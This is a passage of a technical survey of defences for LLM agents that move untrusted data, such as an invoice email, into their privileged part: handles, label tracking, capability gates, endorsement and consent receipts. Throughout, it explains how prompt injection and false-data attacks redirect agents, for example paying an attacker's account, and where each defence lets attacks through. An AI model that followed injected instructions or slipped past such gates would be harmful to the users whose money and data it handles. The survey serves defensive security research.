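# Permission checks, consent and audit receipts for moving untrusted data into the privileged part of an LLM agent

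## What crosses the boundary, and what a gate must check

A large language model (LLM) agent is software that lets a language model take actions as well as answer questions. The model reads a request and picks tools, such as an email client or a payment service, and the surrounding program runs them with the user's authority. Much of what an agent reads, including emails, web pages and shared documents, comes from strangers. This is *untrusted data*, meaning content that an attacker may have written or altered, together with anything computed from it.

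Some designs keep untrusted data away from the model that has the authority to act. A *privileged model* plans and calls tools, while a *quarantined model* reads the untrusted data and has no tools. The privileged model's input, the *privileged prompt*, contains only the user's request and other trusted material. When the plan needs a value from an email, the privileged model uses a *handle*, a reference such as `$ACCOUNT` that stands for the stored value without showing it.

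The privileged side still has to use some untrusted data, or the agent couldn't use the email. A *crossing* happens when untrusted data enters the privileged prompt, or when the program *dereferences* a handle (replaces it with the value it stands for) for a privileged use. A *gate* is trusted code outside the models that allows or refuses a crossing or an action. Deciding what a gate should check is the hard part.

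### An invoice that anyone could have sent

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this morning's invoice from Acme, a supplier. The invoice is an email with the account number in its body, and anyone could have sent it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a paper on agents that keep data from one request to the next, uses nearly the same case. Its invoice contains two separate attacks, a malicious instruction and an account that the attacker owns.

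The instruction is a *prompt injection*, which is text in untrusted data that a model follows as if the user had written it. An attacker might add a line in white type under the total, telling the agent to forward the last ten invoices to some address before paying. Girrens and Wang call this the indirect form, because the attacker plants text for the agent to read later. In the direct form, the attacker types into the prompt. Only the indirect form matters here, because the user is honest.

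Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream reliably separates them by source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, compares this with attacks on databases, where prepared statements keep a query separate from the data a user supplies. LLMs have no equivalent. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. This is unproven, but it is based on a long record of broken defences. The paper therefore treats the model as an untrusted component and puts enforcement outside it.

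The account number is a different problem because it contains no instruction. A model immune to prompt injection would still pay the attacker, since the user asked it to pay the invoice and the invoice lists the attacker's account.

Security engineers knew of this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a timesharing company, that had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records. The compiler had its own authority and that of the user who ran it, but had no way to specify which to use for each file.

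A *confused deputy* is a program tricked in this way into using its authority for someone else. In the invoice case, the user supplies the authority to pay, but the attacker supplies the payee's name. The payment service then receives a well-formed call from an agent that has permission to pay.

### Text in the prompt, or a value at the tool

If the body of the email enters the privileged prompt, the attacker's words appear next to the user's and can change which tools run, in what order, and with what arguments. Girrens and Wang describe this as an attack on control flow. The account number crosses as well, but the main worry is now that a hidden instruction could start payments nobody asked for.

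With handles, the privileged model writes a call such as `pay(to=$ACCOUNT, amount=$AMOUNT)` without seeing either value. The quarantined model extracts the account number from the email, and the program stores it and inserts it only at the payment tool. The attacker can't add a step to this plan but can still choose who gets the money. Girrens and Wang describe this as an attack on data flow and stress that it needs no malicious instruction, because the agent can follow the user's intended sequence of actions exactly and still pay the wrong account.

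The distinction is a little less clear in a running system. Suppose the plan has a branch that pays at once if the total is below 500 dollars and otherwise asks the user. The total comes from the email, so a value selects what the agent does, though only from options the privileged model wrote beforehand. A tool may also pass the dereferenced value to another model, where the digits, or whatever the attacker put in their place, are text in a prompt again. A gate must therefore check both the value and what the destination will do with it.

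### Labels that spread

To check a crossing, the gate has to recognise untrusted data when it arrives, possibly after several rounds of copying, summarising and arithmetic. The standard tool is a label that follows the data. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the rule for derived values. Every object $a$ has a security class $\underline{a}$. The relation $A \to B$ means that information in class $A$ may flow into class $B$, and an operator $\oplus$ combines classes. A program may write the value $f(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ into an object $b$ only if

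$$\underline{a_1} \oplus \dots \oplus \underline{a_n} \to \underline{b}.$$

The combined class does not depend on the function $f$, so processing alone cannot make a value less secret or more trusted. Denning's examples concern secrecy, where a mixture of secret and public inputs counts as secret. Integrity works the same way, so a mixture of trusted and untrusted inputs is untrusted. If the agent converts Acme's total from euros to dollars at a trusted exchange rate, the dollar figure is still untrusted. The quarantined model's summary of the email is also untrusted, even if it looks harmless.

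Denning also separated explicit flows from implicit ones. The statement `if a = 0 then b := 0` creates an implicit flow. If `b` starts out nonzero, anyone who looks at it afterwards learns whether `a` was zero, even when the assignment never ran. Similarly, in an agent, telling the privileged model whether a handle resolved to a valid account gives it one bit of information about the email. Refusals also leak information. Denning describes a program that conveys a secret number $x$ by causing $x$ security violations, which someone then counts in a log of aborted operations. SPA closes a related channel by planning once per request and returning no verification result to the planner.

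Labels on an LLM's output are coarse because nobody can say with confidence which part of the input shaped which part of the output. The cautious choice is to give all later output the most restrictive label of anything the model has read. Girrens and Wang describe FIDES, an agent system that keeps such a label for the planner's whole context and checks each tool call against it.

What should happen, then, when a trusted program wants to read untrusted data? MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the report behind what the field calls the Biba integrity model, worked through several answers for military computers, and they carry over to agents rather well. Write $il(s)$ for the integrity level of a program $s$ and $il(o)$ for that of an object $o$. Under the *low-water mark* policy, reading lowers the reader:

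$$il'(s) = \min\big(il(s),\, il(o)\big).$$

A privileged model that read the email would drop to the email's level and could no longer make payments that require trusted input. MITRE admits that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice, because a program can lose access to its own work and can recover only by restarting.

The *strict integrity* policy forbids the read instead. A program may observe only objects at its own level or above, and modify only objects at its own level or below. Handles follow this pattern and share the drawback MITRE identified, that much of what a program might want to read becomes inaccessible. The *ring* policy lets a program read anything and restricts only what it may modify, so the program must validate what it reads. Someone might verify that a small conventional program does this, but relying on an LLM to do it reintroduces the trust in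 the model that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns against. MITRE also sketched an audit variant that blocks nothing and records, for each object, the lowest integrity level of any information that could have gone into it.

None of this lets the agent pay Acme safely. Under strict integrity, the account number is untrusted, the payment tool accepts only trusted input, and by design no computation can make the number trusted, so somebody has to make an exception.

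### Endorsement, declassification and the right to perform them

*Endorsement* is an authorised decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted. It relaxes the kind of rule in the MITRE report. *Declassification* relaxes Denning's rule by allowing secret data to flow to someone who could not otherwise see it. Handling the invoice may require both. Someone must endorse the account number before the payment tool will accept it. The agent also needs a declassification if it replies to the email with a copy of the purchase order, because the reply goes to whoever sent the invoice.

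In older, centralised systems, only a trusted security officer could do either. *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) describes Flume, a system that spreads that right among programs. Each process in Flume has a secrecy label and an integrity label, and each label is a set of tags. Every tag $t$ has two permissions, which Flume calls capabilities: $t^+$ to add the tag to a label and $t^-$ to remove it. The effect of using each capability depends on whether the label is for secrecy or integrity.

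| | Owning $t^+$ (add the tag) | Owning $t^-$ (remove the tag) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy label | The process may receive $t$-secret data | The process may declassify the $t$-secret data it has seen |
| Integrity label | The process may endorse its current state as having integrity $t$ | The process may read data that lacks integrity $t$ |

Let $O_p$ be the set of capabilities that process $p$ owns. A change of either label from $L$ to $L'$ is safe if and only if

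$$\{L' - L\}^+ \cup \{L - L'\}^- \subseteq O_p.$$

In words, the process must own the plus capability for each tag it adds and the minus capability for each tag it drops.

Krohn and colleagues illustrate this with an administrator who wants to edit a sensitive startup file with an editor he can't vouch for. A "certifier" process creates a tag $v$ for vendor-certified data, lets every process drop $v$, and reserves $v^+$ for itself. It then starts a child process that has $v$ in its integrity label, and the child gives up $v^+$ before running the editor. The editor can then read only files that carry $v$, so no uncertified library or configuration file can influence the edit.

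The same arrangement would work for the invoice if $v$ meant "verified payee" and the payment tool accepted only account numbers that carry $v$. Flume treats everything from the network as having an empty integrity label, so the number in the email arrives without the tag. The agent does not own $v^+$ and so could not add the tag, but a small trusted process that owns $v^+$ could compare the number with the supplier ledger and endorse it.

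However, the capability $v^+$ specifies only a tag, not the value to be endorsed. A process that owns it can endorse the number from the ledger, or another number that someone swapped in a moment later. Flume requires a process to mark the channels on which it endorses or declassifies, since otherwise every message it sent or received could implicitly do either. This limits where the process can endorse data, but doesn't restrict which values it endorses there.

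### Three things people call a capability

The word "capability" causes confusion in this literature. In Hardy's sense, a capability both identifies an object and authorises its use. His repaired compiler would hold a capability to the statistics file, and the user would pass in another for the debugging output. A user with no capability to the billing file would have none to pass. An account number identifies an account but authorises nothing, so the authority has to come from somewhere else, which is how the deputy gets confused. Flume's $t^+$ and $t^-$ are capabilities of a similar kind, but they govern labels.

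CaMeL, an agent design that passes handles to its privileged model, uses "capability" to mean metadata on a value. Girrens and Wang describe this metadata as a record of where the value came from and who may receive it. The metadata does not grant permission by itself. Each tool has a separate policy that uses the metadata to determine what is allowed, so the security guarantee depends on those policies being correct and complete.

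Agent frameworks often use "capability" more loosely, to mean a tool on the list of those a model can call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) shows why being on that list is not enough. In its example, a merchant's agent has a tool that changes the payout account. Injected text changes the model's proposed argument from `acct_MERCHANT_001` to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The call still runs, because the tool is on the list and the argument has the right type.

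Hardy's sense of permission is the useful one for a gate to rely on, because the permission cannot be forged and covers only a stated use of a stated object.

### The general check

Put together, these pieces give a fairly demanding test. A crossing of value $v$ to destination $d$ passes only if a valid permission names the hash of $v$ and names $d$, has not expired, and comes from a party that the attacker does not control. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, computed so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. With $H$ for the hash function, $t$ for the current time and $A$ for the set of parties under the attacker's control:

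$$\text{pass}(v,d,t) \implies \exists\, p:\ \text{valid}(p) \,\wedge\, p.\text{hash} = H(v) \,\wedge\, p.\text{dest} = d \,\wedge\, t < p.\text{expiry} \,\wedge\, p.\text{issuer} \notin A$$

Each condition blocks a different way of stealing the Acme payment. Without the hash, someone could get permission for one account number and substitute another before the money moves. Without the destination, permission to quote the number in a reply to the user would also allow a payment to it. Without an expiry date, last year's permission would still work after Acme had closed the account and told its customers to use a new one.

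The condition on the issuer prevents an email from being used to verify its own contents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states the general principle that external content cannot expand permissions on its own. Mellafe Zuvic also requires that no part of the policy derive from model output at any stage, including when the policy was first written. Otherwise, a model that had read the attacker's email last week could have added the attacker's account to the list of verified payees.

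The formula covers both kinds of crossing, but a permission tells us much more about the consequences of a payment than about those of adding text to the privileged prompt. At the payment tool, $v$ is the account number and $d$ is the payee field, so a permission for that pair nearly describes the consequence. When text enters the privileged prompt, $v$ is the body of the email and $d$ is the prompt. The permission then specifies exactly which words go in, but it doesn't limit what the model does after reading them.

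A match also proves only that the account numbers are the same, not that the account belongs to Acme. If the user approves the attacker's account, every condition holds and the attacker gets paid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges more generally that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the user intended, and that verifying this remains an open research problem.

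The gate itself must also meet the MITRE report's three requirements for any such monitor: every access passes through it, nobody unauthorised can modify it, and someone can prove that it enforces its intended policy. Few designs keep all the conditions in the formula, and some leave one out on purpose. Flume's capabilities specify neither a value nor an expiry date. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's gate for tool calls, checks arguments against an operator's list of permitted values, so it needs no new permission for each one.

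Designers take four approaches to what a gate should check. Some keep untrusted text out of the privileged prompt and pass only handles. Some let trusted code release narrow, typed values, such as a string of digits of a fixed length. Some let the text in and restrict what the agent may do afterwards. Others want an *approver*, a person or a model, to consent to the crossing, and want the gate to keep a *receipt*, a record of its decision that reveals later tampering. Even the first three approaches need someone's approval for some values, such as a new supplier's account number. It therefore matters for all of them whether an approval covers exactly the value that crosses and how it will be used, whether the approver can judge what the gate shows, and whether the record proves that anyone consented.

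## Keeping untrusted text out and passing only handles

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) that the model with access to tools should never read untrusted text. He thought every obvious way of making a model ignore hidden instructions had already failed, so he asked what kind of assistant people could safely build in the meantime.

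Willison's design uses a privileged model, a quarantined model and a *controller*, which is ordinary software. Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email, store it as `$VAR1`, and then get a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller pastes the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the output as `$VAR2`, and sends the privileged model only a notice that the summary is ready. The privileged model then outputs a sentence containing `$VAR2`, and the controller inserts the summary when it displays the sentence to the user. Willison assumes that the quarantined model may "go rogue at any moment", so its output must also stay out of the privileged prompt, even after further processing. He allows an exception for output that the controller can check against a fixed list of categories.

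The best argument for this design is that its safety doesn't depend on recognising attacks. A filter that looks for injected instructions will miss some, and an attacker can keep rewording an email until it gets past. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is useless for security because attackers will look for the other 1%. With handles, the wording of the email can't change the plan, since the model that makes the plan never reads the email. An attacker who fully controls the quarantined model still can't call a tool and can only return a false value. Checking that value before it reaches a known destination is much easier than predicting what a model will do after reading a page of text.

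Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that leaks untrusted text into the privileged prompt defeats the protection. The user also reads the quarantined model's output, so an injected instruction could make that model tell the user to copy a block of encoded private data and paste it into the attacker's website. But an agent whose privileged model reads the email directly can mislead its user in the same way, and the attacker can also reach its tools.

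### A plan written as code

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the two models and adds checks on the values that move between tools. The privileged model reads the user's request and turns it into a program. For the Acme invoice, a program in the style of the examples that Willison gives might look like this:

```python
email = get_last_email()
account = query_quarantined_llm(
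    "Find the account number in [email]",
    output_schema=AccountNumber)
amount = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the total in [email]",
    output_schema=Money)
pay(to=account, amount=amount)
```

The designers chose a restricted version of Python because language models already write Python well. A custom interpreter parses the program into a tree and executes it node by node, so it can track where each value came from and apply rules before a tool runs.

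The first line fetches the email. The policy can always allow this because the text goes into a variable, not into the privileged prompt. The next two statements send the email to the quarantined model, which must answer in the requested format. This is the only point where a model reads the attacker's words, and it can only use them to fill in `account` and `amount`.

CaMeL's interpreter keeps metadata on each value's sources and permitted readers. Because it computes `account` from `email`, `account` inherits the email's untrusted source. When the interpreter reaches `pay`, it checks the arguments' metadata against that tool's policy. In Willison's example, the agent may send an email without asking if the user's policies list the recipient as trusted. Otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve the message. A payment tool could likewise pay known accounts without asking and request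 approval for the rest.

The user therefore sees a question only at the last line, when the interpreter can show a specific account number and no money has moved. The separation also improves privacy, because the company that hosts the privileged model never sees the email, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

### A sound plan with the wrong account number

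The policy check addresses a gap that Debenedetti and colleagues found in the original pattern. In their example, the user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document, and send it. But the quarantined model reads the notes, so an attacker who can write in them can make it return a different address. The agent then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

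The Acme payment has the same weakness. The email may list the attacker's account, or it may show Acme's real number to a human reader while hiding an instruction for the quarantined model to return a different one. In both cases the model returns a well-formed account number, so the output satisfies the schema and the program runs as written.

Acme's real account number would also have the same metadata tags as the false one, because both would come from an email and pass through the quarantined model. A policy based only on the source must therefore allow both or refuse both. Distinguishing them requires something else, such as a list of accounts the user has paid before or a person who can check.

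If the user already has Acme on file, the privileged model can write a plan that looks up the account number in the supplier ledger and takes only the amount from the email. This is probably the best argument for handles in the invoice case, because using them makes the designer decide which values must come from the attacker's text. For a new supplier, though, the email may be the only source of the account number.

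*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) calls this kind of attack *data injection* and measures it separately from prompt injection. It extends AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with false data such as phishing links and misinformation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no defence, injected instructions succeeded in 12.37% of tasks and false data in 38.14%. With GPT-4o, the rates were 73.20% and 45.36%. The paper defines success broadly, counting any case where the attacker's data directly enters a privileged operation. Even so, Claude's better resistance to injected instructions didn't carry over to false data.

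Kim and colleagues also built a version of f-secure, an earlier design that gives its planner references instead of untrusted data but doesn't check where the data goes. Their version stopped the injected instructions but remained vulnerable to the false data, as expected from the Acme example.

### Deciding what to hide

CaMeL hides every tool result from the privileged model, including harmless ones. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that hides only what would contaminate the planner, the paper's name for the privileged side of the agent.

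Each piece of data in FIDES has a label with an integrity part and a confidentiality part. In the simplest version, data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and public (L) or secret (H). A finer version lists the people who could have written the data and the people who may read it. When FIDES combines two values, it takes the union of the writers and the intersection of the readers. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text that draws on both.

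The planner's context, meaning everything it has read so far, also has a label. Without hiding, one untrusted email would make the whole context untrusted, as under MITRE's low-water mark policy. FIDES prevents this by comparing labels before it shows the planner a tool result. Let $\ell_\sigma$ be the label of the context and $\ell$ the label of a field in the result, and read $\ell \sqsubseteq \ell_\sigma$ as "$\ell$ is no more restrictive than $\ell_\sigma$". FIDES hides the field whenever

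$$\ell \not\sqsubseteq \ell_\sigma.$$

The system stores an untrusted field and its label in a new variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. For an emailed invoice, the planner might receive the date and an authenticated sender address, but only the name `#read_emails_0.body` in place of the body. The planner's own label does not change, so it can still call tools that require a trusted context.

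When the planner calls a tool, FIDES replaces the variable names with their contents and checks the labels of the arguments along with that of the call. One of the policies that Costa and colleagues describe allows a consequential call $f$ only if everything about it is trusted:

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = (\mathbf{T}, \_)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the label of the decision to call the tool, $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ are the labels of its arguments, $\sqcup$ combines labels, and the blank means confidentiality doesn't matter for this check. This policy blocks the Acme payment because the account number is untrusted, even if it is Acme's real one.

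A policy can also set different rules for different arguments. For a messaging tool, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring that the call and the recipient come from a trusted context, while allowing untrusted text in the message. In a payment, the payee corresponds to the recipient, so the same reasoning would require a trusted account number, which something outside the email would have to endorse.

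FIDES also lets the planner read the contents of a variable. This adds the contents to the planner's context and updates the context's label to match, so the policies may then block consequential calls. Short typed answers, such as a yes or no from a quarantined model, can be treated less strictly.

### What FIDES promises about secrets

*Noninterference*, the standard formal goal for keeping secrets, requires that changing secret data never affect anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues considered this too strict for agents. Once an agent had called a tool that might read a secret, noninterference would in practice forbid almost any later tool call with visible effects.

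They prove a weaker property called *explicit secrecy*. Take one path through the agent's possible actions, and let $g$ be the combined effect of that path on the stored data. Let $d_1$ be the stored data that led the agent down this path, and write $d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2$ if $d_1$ and $d_2$ agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every such $d_2$,

$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \implies g(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} g(d_2).$$

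If the agent performs the same actions on two sets of data that differ only in their secrets, the public results are the same, so it can't copy a secret into a public message. But this property doesn't cover Denning's implicit flows, so an agent that emails the accountant only when the bank balance is low can still reveal something about the balance. The proof also assumes the model is deterministic and leaves out side channels such as timing.

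Similar leaks affect CaMeL. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of a loop that fetches a web page *n* times, where *n* is secret. The requests don't contain *n*, but whoever runs the website can learn it by counting them in the access log.

Explicit secrecy wouldn't protect the Acme payment, because an agent can satisfy it while sending money to the attacker. FIDES relies on its integrity policies to prevent that.

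### Authority outside the models

Handles keep the attacker's words away from the privileged model, but the quarantined side often needs some access, for example to search the web. Kim and colleagues' system, Prompt Flow Integrity, gives each side a different access token, a credential that an online service checks before it acts. The trusted agent's token carries all the user's permissions, while the untrusted agent's token permits nothing by default, though a developer can extend it to public data or a particular folder. If injected text leads the untrusted agent to request a private file that its token does not cover, the request fails.

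The trusted agent receives untrusted results as handles called *data IDs*, such as `#DATA0`. To extract information from them, it starts a fresh untrusted agent and sends it the relevant data IDs and a response format, such as a date and a location. The answer comes back as new data IDs. The names of the requested fields may reveal part of the user's task to the untrusted agent, which Kim and colleagues accept as a small and necessary declassification.

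Prompt Flow Integrity alerts the user when the trusted agent passes a data ID to a tool that the untrusted agent may not use, or includes a data ID in an answer to the user. A payment to the account number in Acme's email would trigger an alert showing the raw number, its source and the argument it would fill. The system departs from the strict rule only when the user asks the agent to follow installation instructions from the web. The trusted agent can then request the text as a prompt, and if the user says they fully trust the text, it enters the trusted agent's context unchanged.

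*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) assumes that an attacker may have taken over the planning model completely. The model can propose actions, but only a separate program, the *executor*, can reach the email or payment service to carry them out.

When a tool returns protected data, a trusted *gateway* stores the original and gives the planner a reference ID. The gateway can generate the ID as

$$\text{hid} = \text{HMAC-SHA256}(k_{\text{handle}},\ \text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{session} \,\|\, \text{object}).$$

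HMAC-SHA256 produces an unpredictable string from its input and a secret key, here $k_{\text{handle}}$. The nonce is a number the gateway uses only once, and $\|$ joins the inputs. Someone who obtains the ID can get the account number only by looking up the ID in the trusted store, because the ID is neither a hash nor an encrypted copy of the stored value.

The store also keeps the conditions for using each ID: the authenticated caller, the session it belongs to, its expiry time, the version of the stored object, and the external destinations that may receive the value. For example, an ID for Acme's account number that permits only the payment service can't be used to send the number by email, and it can't be used at all after it expires.

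The planner can copy an ID into its memory or pass it to another agent, but can't dereference it. When the planner proposes an action, a policy engine approves or refuses the complete request. At the moment of action, which Ma and Schmid call *commit*, the executor checks that the request still matches the approval, that the approval is recent, and that nobody has used it. The executor dereferences the ID and calls the outside service only after these checks pass.

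A compromised planner could try to guess an ID that the gateway had issued to someone else. If IDs have $\kappa$ bits, and there are $N$ valid ones, $q$ guesses succeed with probability at most about

$$\frac{qN}{2^{\kappa}}.$$

If a million 128-bit IDs are valid, an attacker who makes a billion guesses has a probability of roughly $3 \times 10^{-24}$ of finding one. A failed guess returns only a generic refusal, so the attacker learns nothing useful from it.

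The version of SecureClaw that Ma and Schmid tested still lets some untrusted text reach the planner. The gateway sends a short summary with each ID, because many tasks are impossible without one. Fixed rules produce the summary without a language model. They keep up to eight items from each list and the first 512 characters of each text field, replace account numbers and email addresses with tokens, and remove certain suspicious markers. An instruction can easily fit in 512 characters. In 12 pairs of inputs that differed only in the opening of a text body, the summaries differed every time, so the opening does reach the planner. SecureClaw then relies on the executor and its policies to stop a misled planner from doing harm.

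### How the designs did under attack

Costa et al. and Kim et al. each tested their own system. Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw and ran CaMeL's published code on the same AgentDojo attacks. They ran CaMeL through an adapter and did not name the model. Agent Security Bench (ASB) is another collection of attacks on agents that use tools, and AgentBench OS is a set of tasks that agents perform with shell commands. The FIDES row has no percentages because Costa et al. report the number of successful attacks.

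| System | Benchmark | Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | Not stated | Not given for this run | 0 of 629 |
| FIDES with policies | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 152 | 0 |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | AgentDojo with added false data | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.18% to 81.44% of tasks | 0% |
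| Prompt Flow Integrity | AgentBench OS with added attacks | The same four | 94.74% to 100% of tasks | 0% |
| SecureClaw | AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 31.48% | 0.64% (4 of 629) |
| SecureClaw | ASB | GPT-4o-mini | 91.65% | 0 of 2,000 |

The FIDES experiments provide the most direct evidence that the planner should not read untrusted text. With policy checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, which still hid text in variables but let the planner open them. Costa and colleagues also tested a simpler planner that could pass variables to tools but never open them. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it, even without policy checks.

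The zero for FIDES with policies excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successful. Costa and colleagues removed them after inspecting them by hand. One reason they give for such corrections is that some attacks alter a piece of text without changing the agent's actions. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels could not miss an attack. Someone who deploys the system would not know in advance which fields attackers will use. The tested policies did not check tool arguments, which suggests that they would have allowed a false account number in a variable.

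Prompt Flow Integrity's 0% attack success rates depend heavily on how Kim and colleagues count successes. They treat an attack as unsuccessful whenever the system alerts the user, because the user might refuse. An agent with no separation that asks about every tool call also scores 0% by this rule. Prompt Flow Integrity reached the same score with fewer alerts, 1.49 per AgentDojo task compared with 4.11. The result therefore shows that the alerts appeared where they should, but it is weak evidence of how many attacks would have failed with a real user answering them.

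None of SecureClaw's AgentDojo runs used a confirmation, so its result there doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Four attacks succeeded against SecureClaw and none against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The difference in security could easily be due to chance, because if the two systems were equally secure, all four successful attacks would be against the same system about one time in eight.

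The ASB result is less relevant to the invoice because Ma and Schmid used direct prompt injection in that test, and the user in the Acme example is honest. But it suggests that SecureClaw's protection still works when the model changes. Ma and Schmid repeated the 2,000 attacks with four other models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen3.7-Plus, and none succeeded. Without the defence, the attacks succeeded 64.6% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna and 85.4% against Qwen3.7-Plus.

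In one of SecureClaw's four failures on AgentDojo, the agent performed a permitted action on the wrong object. In the other three, Ma and Schmid found that the policy allowed the type of action but the attacker had chosen its target, which is also what happens when an agent pays the wrong account. In their separate payment test, the executor blocked all four attacks: changing the amount, redirecting the money, forging an approval and reusing an old one. Those attacks all tamper with an approval or an approved request, so the test doesn't cover a request that already contains the attacker's account number when the policy engine approves it.

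## Letting trusted code release narrow, typed values

Handles work well when the user's request alone determines the whole plan, but many requests don't. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay Acme's invoice if it is due this week and otherwise set a reminder. The next tool call depends on a date in the email, so the privileged side needs some information about that date.

Costa and colleagues define this kind of dependence exactly. Let $[\![t]\!]\,d$ be the set of action sequences that complete task $t$ when the agent's data sources contain $d$, leaving out queries to the model. If $D$ is the set of all contents the sources might have, the task is *data independent* when some single sequence works for every one of them:

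$$\bigcap_{d \in D} [\![t]\!]\,d \neq \varnothing$$

An agent that passes handles around without learning anything about their contents can complete only data-independent tasks. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by hand and found that 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of messaging tasks were data dependent, compared with 10% of travel tasks and 5% of office tasks. Even when a plan has both branches written in advance, untrusted data such as the contents of an email determines which one runs, so these tasks require that data to have some influence on the privileged part of the agent.

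The safest value to admit is one too narrow to carry an instruction, and ordinary deterministic code should decide which values qualify. However an attacker words an email, a yes-or-no result allows only two outcomes, and a developer can test both before anyone uses the agent. The checking code also has no prompt, so instructions in the email can't change how it behaves.

### How much a value can carry

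FIDES lets its planner look at hidden data in this limited way. In one example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to read the top three emails and create a calendar event if any contains a meeting request. FIDES hides the emails in a variable. The planner asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request and allows only true or false as an answer. *Constrained decoding* enforces this by letting the model produce only tokens that fit the format. The planner reads the answer and, if it is true, has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into a second variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planner reading it.

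An answer extracted from emails is still untrusted, because whoever wrote the emails can influence it. FIDES lets a policy accept it anyway by adding the value's type to its security label. Types are ranked by how much information they can carry, from true/false, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can then permit a consequential call after the planner has read an untrusted true/false answer, but refuse the call if the planner has read untrusted free text.

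A value with $N$ possible settings carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, and $k$ such values carry at most $k \log_2 N$ bits. This gives a rough idea of how much information might pass from Acme's email into the privileged part of the agent.

| What crosses | Possible values | Maximum information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A yes/no answer | $2$ | 1 bit |
| A choice among eight options | $8$ | 3 bits |
| A ten-digit account number | $10^{10}$ | About 33 bits |
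| 100 characters of plain text (95 printable characters) | $95^{100}$ | About 657 bits |
| Text of any length | No limit | No limit |

A 100-character string can easily hold an instruction to forward the last ten invoices, but a three-bit value only lets an attacker choose among eight options the developer has already written.

These limits apply to a single answer, but a planner may ask many questions. Twenty yes/no answers can distinguish more than a million cases. The FIDES type labels don't record how many answers have been released, because combining two true/false labels gives another true/false label. A developer who wants to limit the total would need a separate counter.

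The number of bits also doesn't indicate how much harm an answer can cause. If the planner's question is whether the email shows that a manager approved the payment, one false "yes" could be enough to send the money. A yes/no question is safe only if either answer would be safe to act on, even if an attacker chose it.

Costa and colleagues argue that a true/false value is unlikely to cause a prompt injection on its own, which seems right. They have not tested this claim on AgentDojo, where they left out constrained decoding because most of the tasks didn't need it.

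*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes Trinity, a design that lets more through to the privileged side. A low-privilege "planner" reads untrusted documents, and a high-privilege "worker" carries out authorised actions. The worker receives only labelled, normalised summaries or extracted fields. An extracted field can be as narrow as a FIDES answer, but a summary is free text, so it could still carry an instruction from the original document.

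Bhattarai and Vu allow for imperfect normalisation by relying on a deterministic gate that compares every proposed action with a finite list of action types and a policy. Under one sample rule, if the latest input is untrusted, the gate blocks any action that reads confidential material unless the user confirms it. Most of Trinity's protection therefore comes from restricting actions, with the narrower input as a second layer. The paper sets targets, including no forbidden tool calls and less than a 10% loss in task success, but reports no experiments.

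### Minting a release for one field

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, specifies where each value may go as well as how narrow it must be. He calls the underlying problem *authority laundering*, in which a value that should serve only as evidence ends up selecting or authorising an action. In his example, a coding agent reads the log from an automated build. The agent can reasonably use the log to find out which file failed, but the log shouldn't determine which database command is run or whether a change is marked as approved.

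Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) requires a policy that classifies every field of every tool call. *Protected* fields, such as the tool name, recipient, file path and approval status, determine what the call does or whether it may happen. Untrusted data can reach a protected field only through a *typed release*. For the file named in the log, the process goes like this:

1. A model reads the log and proposes a path, which is still untrusted.
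2. Trusted code rewrites the path in a standard form and resolves it against a trusted snapshot of the repository.
3. A validator checks that the path falls within the area the policy allows.
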